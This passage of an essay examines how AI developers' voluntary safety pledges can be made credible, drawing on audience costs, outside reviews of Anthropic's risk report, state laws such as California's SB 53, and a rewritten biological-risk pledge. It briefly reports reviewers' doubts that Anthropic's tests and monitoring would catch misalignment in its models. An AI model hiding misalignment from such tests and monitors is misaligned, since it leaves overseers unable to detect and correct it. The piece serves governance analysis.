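Companies that drop a public promise can also lose support, though that loss is less definite than losing a deposit. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon used "audience costs" to explain why governments sometimes believe each other's threats. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down loses support at home. Because the other government knows this, it has more reason to believe a public threat than a private one.

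Michael Tomz tested whether voters disapprove of leaders who back down from public threats in survey experiments published in 2007. He asked Americans to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to stop the invader and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but people disapproved more of the president who had made the threat. They disapproved even more when the president had escalated further before backing down.

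An audience can hold an AI company to a promise only if it finds out that the company broke it, wants the promise kept, and has some way to punish the company. Tomz told his respondents that the president had backed down, but an AI company's audience may not hear about a broken promise. Journalists hardly noticed when companies missed their climate targets. Each group that might hold an AI developer to its promises has a weakness.

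| Audience | What it can see | What it can do | Why it may not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Much of what the company does | Object, report a breach, resign | Their pay depends on the company |
| Customers | The product and public documents | Buy from a competitor | They may prefer an earlier release |
| Investors | Public documents and financial filings | Sell shares, replace directors | Keeping the promise may cost them money |
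| Outside reviewers | Whatever the company shows them | Publish criticism | The company can end their access |
| Courts | Evidence in a case | Order payment | Someone must bring a case under a law or contract |

Investors are the least likely to hold an AI developer to a promise, since share prices tended to fall after companies set credible climate targets. They might even reward a developer for dropping an expensive promise.

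Staff are better placed to hold a company to its promises, because they know the most and many of them care about safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets them report possible breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the official in charge of the policy. The company also promises to protect them from retaliation and says it won't use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Most developers' written policies offer less. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve safety frameworks they examined scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

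### What can an outside reviewer do?

Anthropic's own policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times.

In a full review, Anthropic gives the reviewers the report with almost nothing removed and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, say where they disagree and judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. They can't have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. The trust must approve the reviewers.

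In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR had no power to require those changes, so this is a modest example of public criticism having an effect.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) more harshly than their overall conclusion suggests. The report had argued, among other things, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment present throughout its models' behaviour. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling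 out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic about the present, but their reason for agreeing will get weaker as Anthropic trains more capable models. Someone who read only the public report would have missed this.

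Reviewers who see more private information may be able to publish less of their evidence. For the October review, METR's team saw only the internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing from what they wrote. For its work on automated research the following month, METR also received a lot of other private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing in general terms, but readers couldn't check the evidence and had to trust METR's judgement.

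That makes the reviewer's independence more important. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Anthropic's rules forbid reviewers from living with its employees, but not from sharing an office building with them.

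As Gyges rightly says, METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But the October review shows that people with social ties to a company can still criticise it severely. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a bad review, outsiders would at least notice, so the arrangement would be somewhat harder to drop than a goal that nobody was checking.

### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

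A company that breaks a law can be punished whether or not anyone is paying attention to its reputation. Three American states have passed laws that turn parts of voluntary safety policies into legal duties for large developers.

California's SB 53, which came first, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, including its approach to models it uses internally, and to follow it. The company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could discourage false self-reports, though it wouldn't punish someone who sincerely believed a borderline result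 was a success.

New York's RAISE Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, a first among the states according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
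| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California's SB 53 makes it harder for a company to break a safety promise secretly than to withdraw it openly. Suppose Alder's framework promises 30 days of safety tests before every release, and Alder releases a model after ten days. Before 2026 it could have just apologised, but now California can take it to court. Alder could instead change the framework before the release, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

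The $1 million fine is also small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. It is 0.2% of that revenue, like a $100 fine for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The bad publicity from losing a case might hurt the company more than the fine.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

Critics of enforceable promises argue that companies will respond by promising less or using vaguer words. That would be a rational response to SB 53, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise to test for 30 days, but hardly for breaking a promise to test "as appropriate".

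Anthropic provides the clearest evidence for this objection. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deliberately avoids the legal definition of catastrophic risk, and the company covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In a list of criticisms quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin calls that framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended the two documents as necessary for flexibility. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic's more ambitious promises may be no more binding than they were before the law.

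Having two documents can also be seen more favourably, because if the law had covered everything Anthropic published about safety, the company might have deleted its more ambitious goals. Instead, it can keep a modest set of promises that a court can enforce and a longer list of public goals that it might miss.

California's SB 53 probably doesn't explain most of the weakening in developers' frameworks. OpenAI said in April 2025, five months before the law passed, that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a risky model. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. Both companies already had commercial reasons to want more freedom.

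A better test would compare developers above and below the law's revenue limit, using their frameworks from before and after 2026. If the large developers' promises became vaguer and the small ones' didn't, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for other differences between the two groups, such as the large developers' more capable models.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires frameworks that meet set criteria. A company can still choose weak thresholds, but it can't simply leave out a difficult subject.

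### Rewriting a pledge

These findings can help to improve an ordinary safety pledge. Suppose Alder has published this one:

> Alder will rigorously test its most capable models for biological risks and take appropriate action before release.

Alder could release almost any model without breaking this pledge. Here is a version that would be harder to drop:

> From 1 July 2027, Alder will release a new model only after the model has refused at least 198 of 200 new requests for help with making a biological weapon. An outside laboratory will write and send the requests, grade the answers and publish every score. A model that fails must pass a fresh set before release. Alder will try the test on its current model by 1 April 2027. Alder may change this pledge only after giving 90 days' public notice and its reasons, and no change will apply to a model that the laboratory has begun to test.

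The laboratory needs to publish every score because a bad model can get lucky. If a model really helps with 3% of such requests, it has about a 6% chance of passing one test of 200. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.94^10 = 0.46

A model could also pass by refusing to discuss biology at all. Alder would notice when its customers complained, but the laboratory could check for this directly by mixing in harmless questions.

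The evidence for the additions varies a lot in strength.

| Addition | Finding that supports it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A measure: 198 refusals out of 200 | Specific, hard goals improve performance | Good for individuals, uncertain for companies |
| A date: 1 July 2027 | Researchers could count missed and vanished climate targets because the targets had an end date | Good that dates help outsiders check, weak that they increase effort |
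| An outside grader | Students with goals overstated near misses, and people who reported their progress to someone did better | Moderate for individuals, limited for companies |
| An if-then rule: hold the release if the model fails | If-then plans help people reach their goals | Good for individuals, though the effect may be small, and untested when a company has a strong reason to break the rule |
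| An interim step: the trial run in April | Weekly deadlines helped proofreaders | Very weak, because the replication failed |
| A rule for revision | Medical researchers often changed their outcomes without saying so | Good that the problem exists, none that a notice period solves it |

The trial run is worth keeping despite the weak evidence, because it would show whether 198 is a sensible target. If Alder's current model refuses only 120 requests in April, staff may treat the July target as hopeless. Alder can then announce a more realistic one with 90 days' notice. That would delay the first test until after the notice period, but would be better than quietly loosening the grading.

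The new pledge has no penalty for breaking it. Alder could add one by putting the whole text into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then try to fine the company for releasing a model that failed the pledge's requirements, and perhaps for changing the pledge without the promised notice, although no court has decided whether a company can bind itself in that way. Alder's lawyers would probably advise against doing this. Most of the smokers in the Philippines also turned down the chance to accept a penalty for failing.
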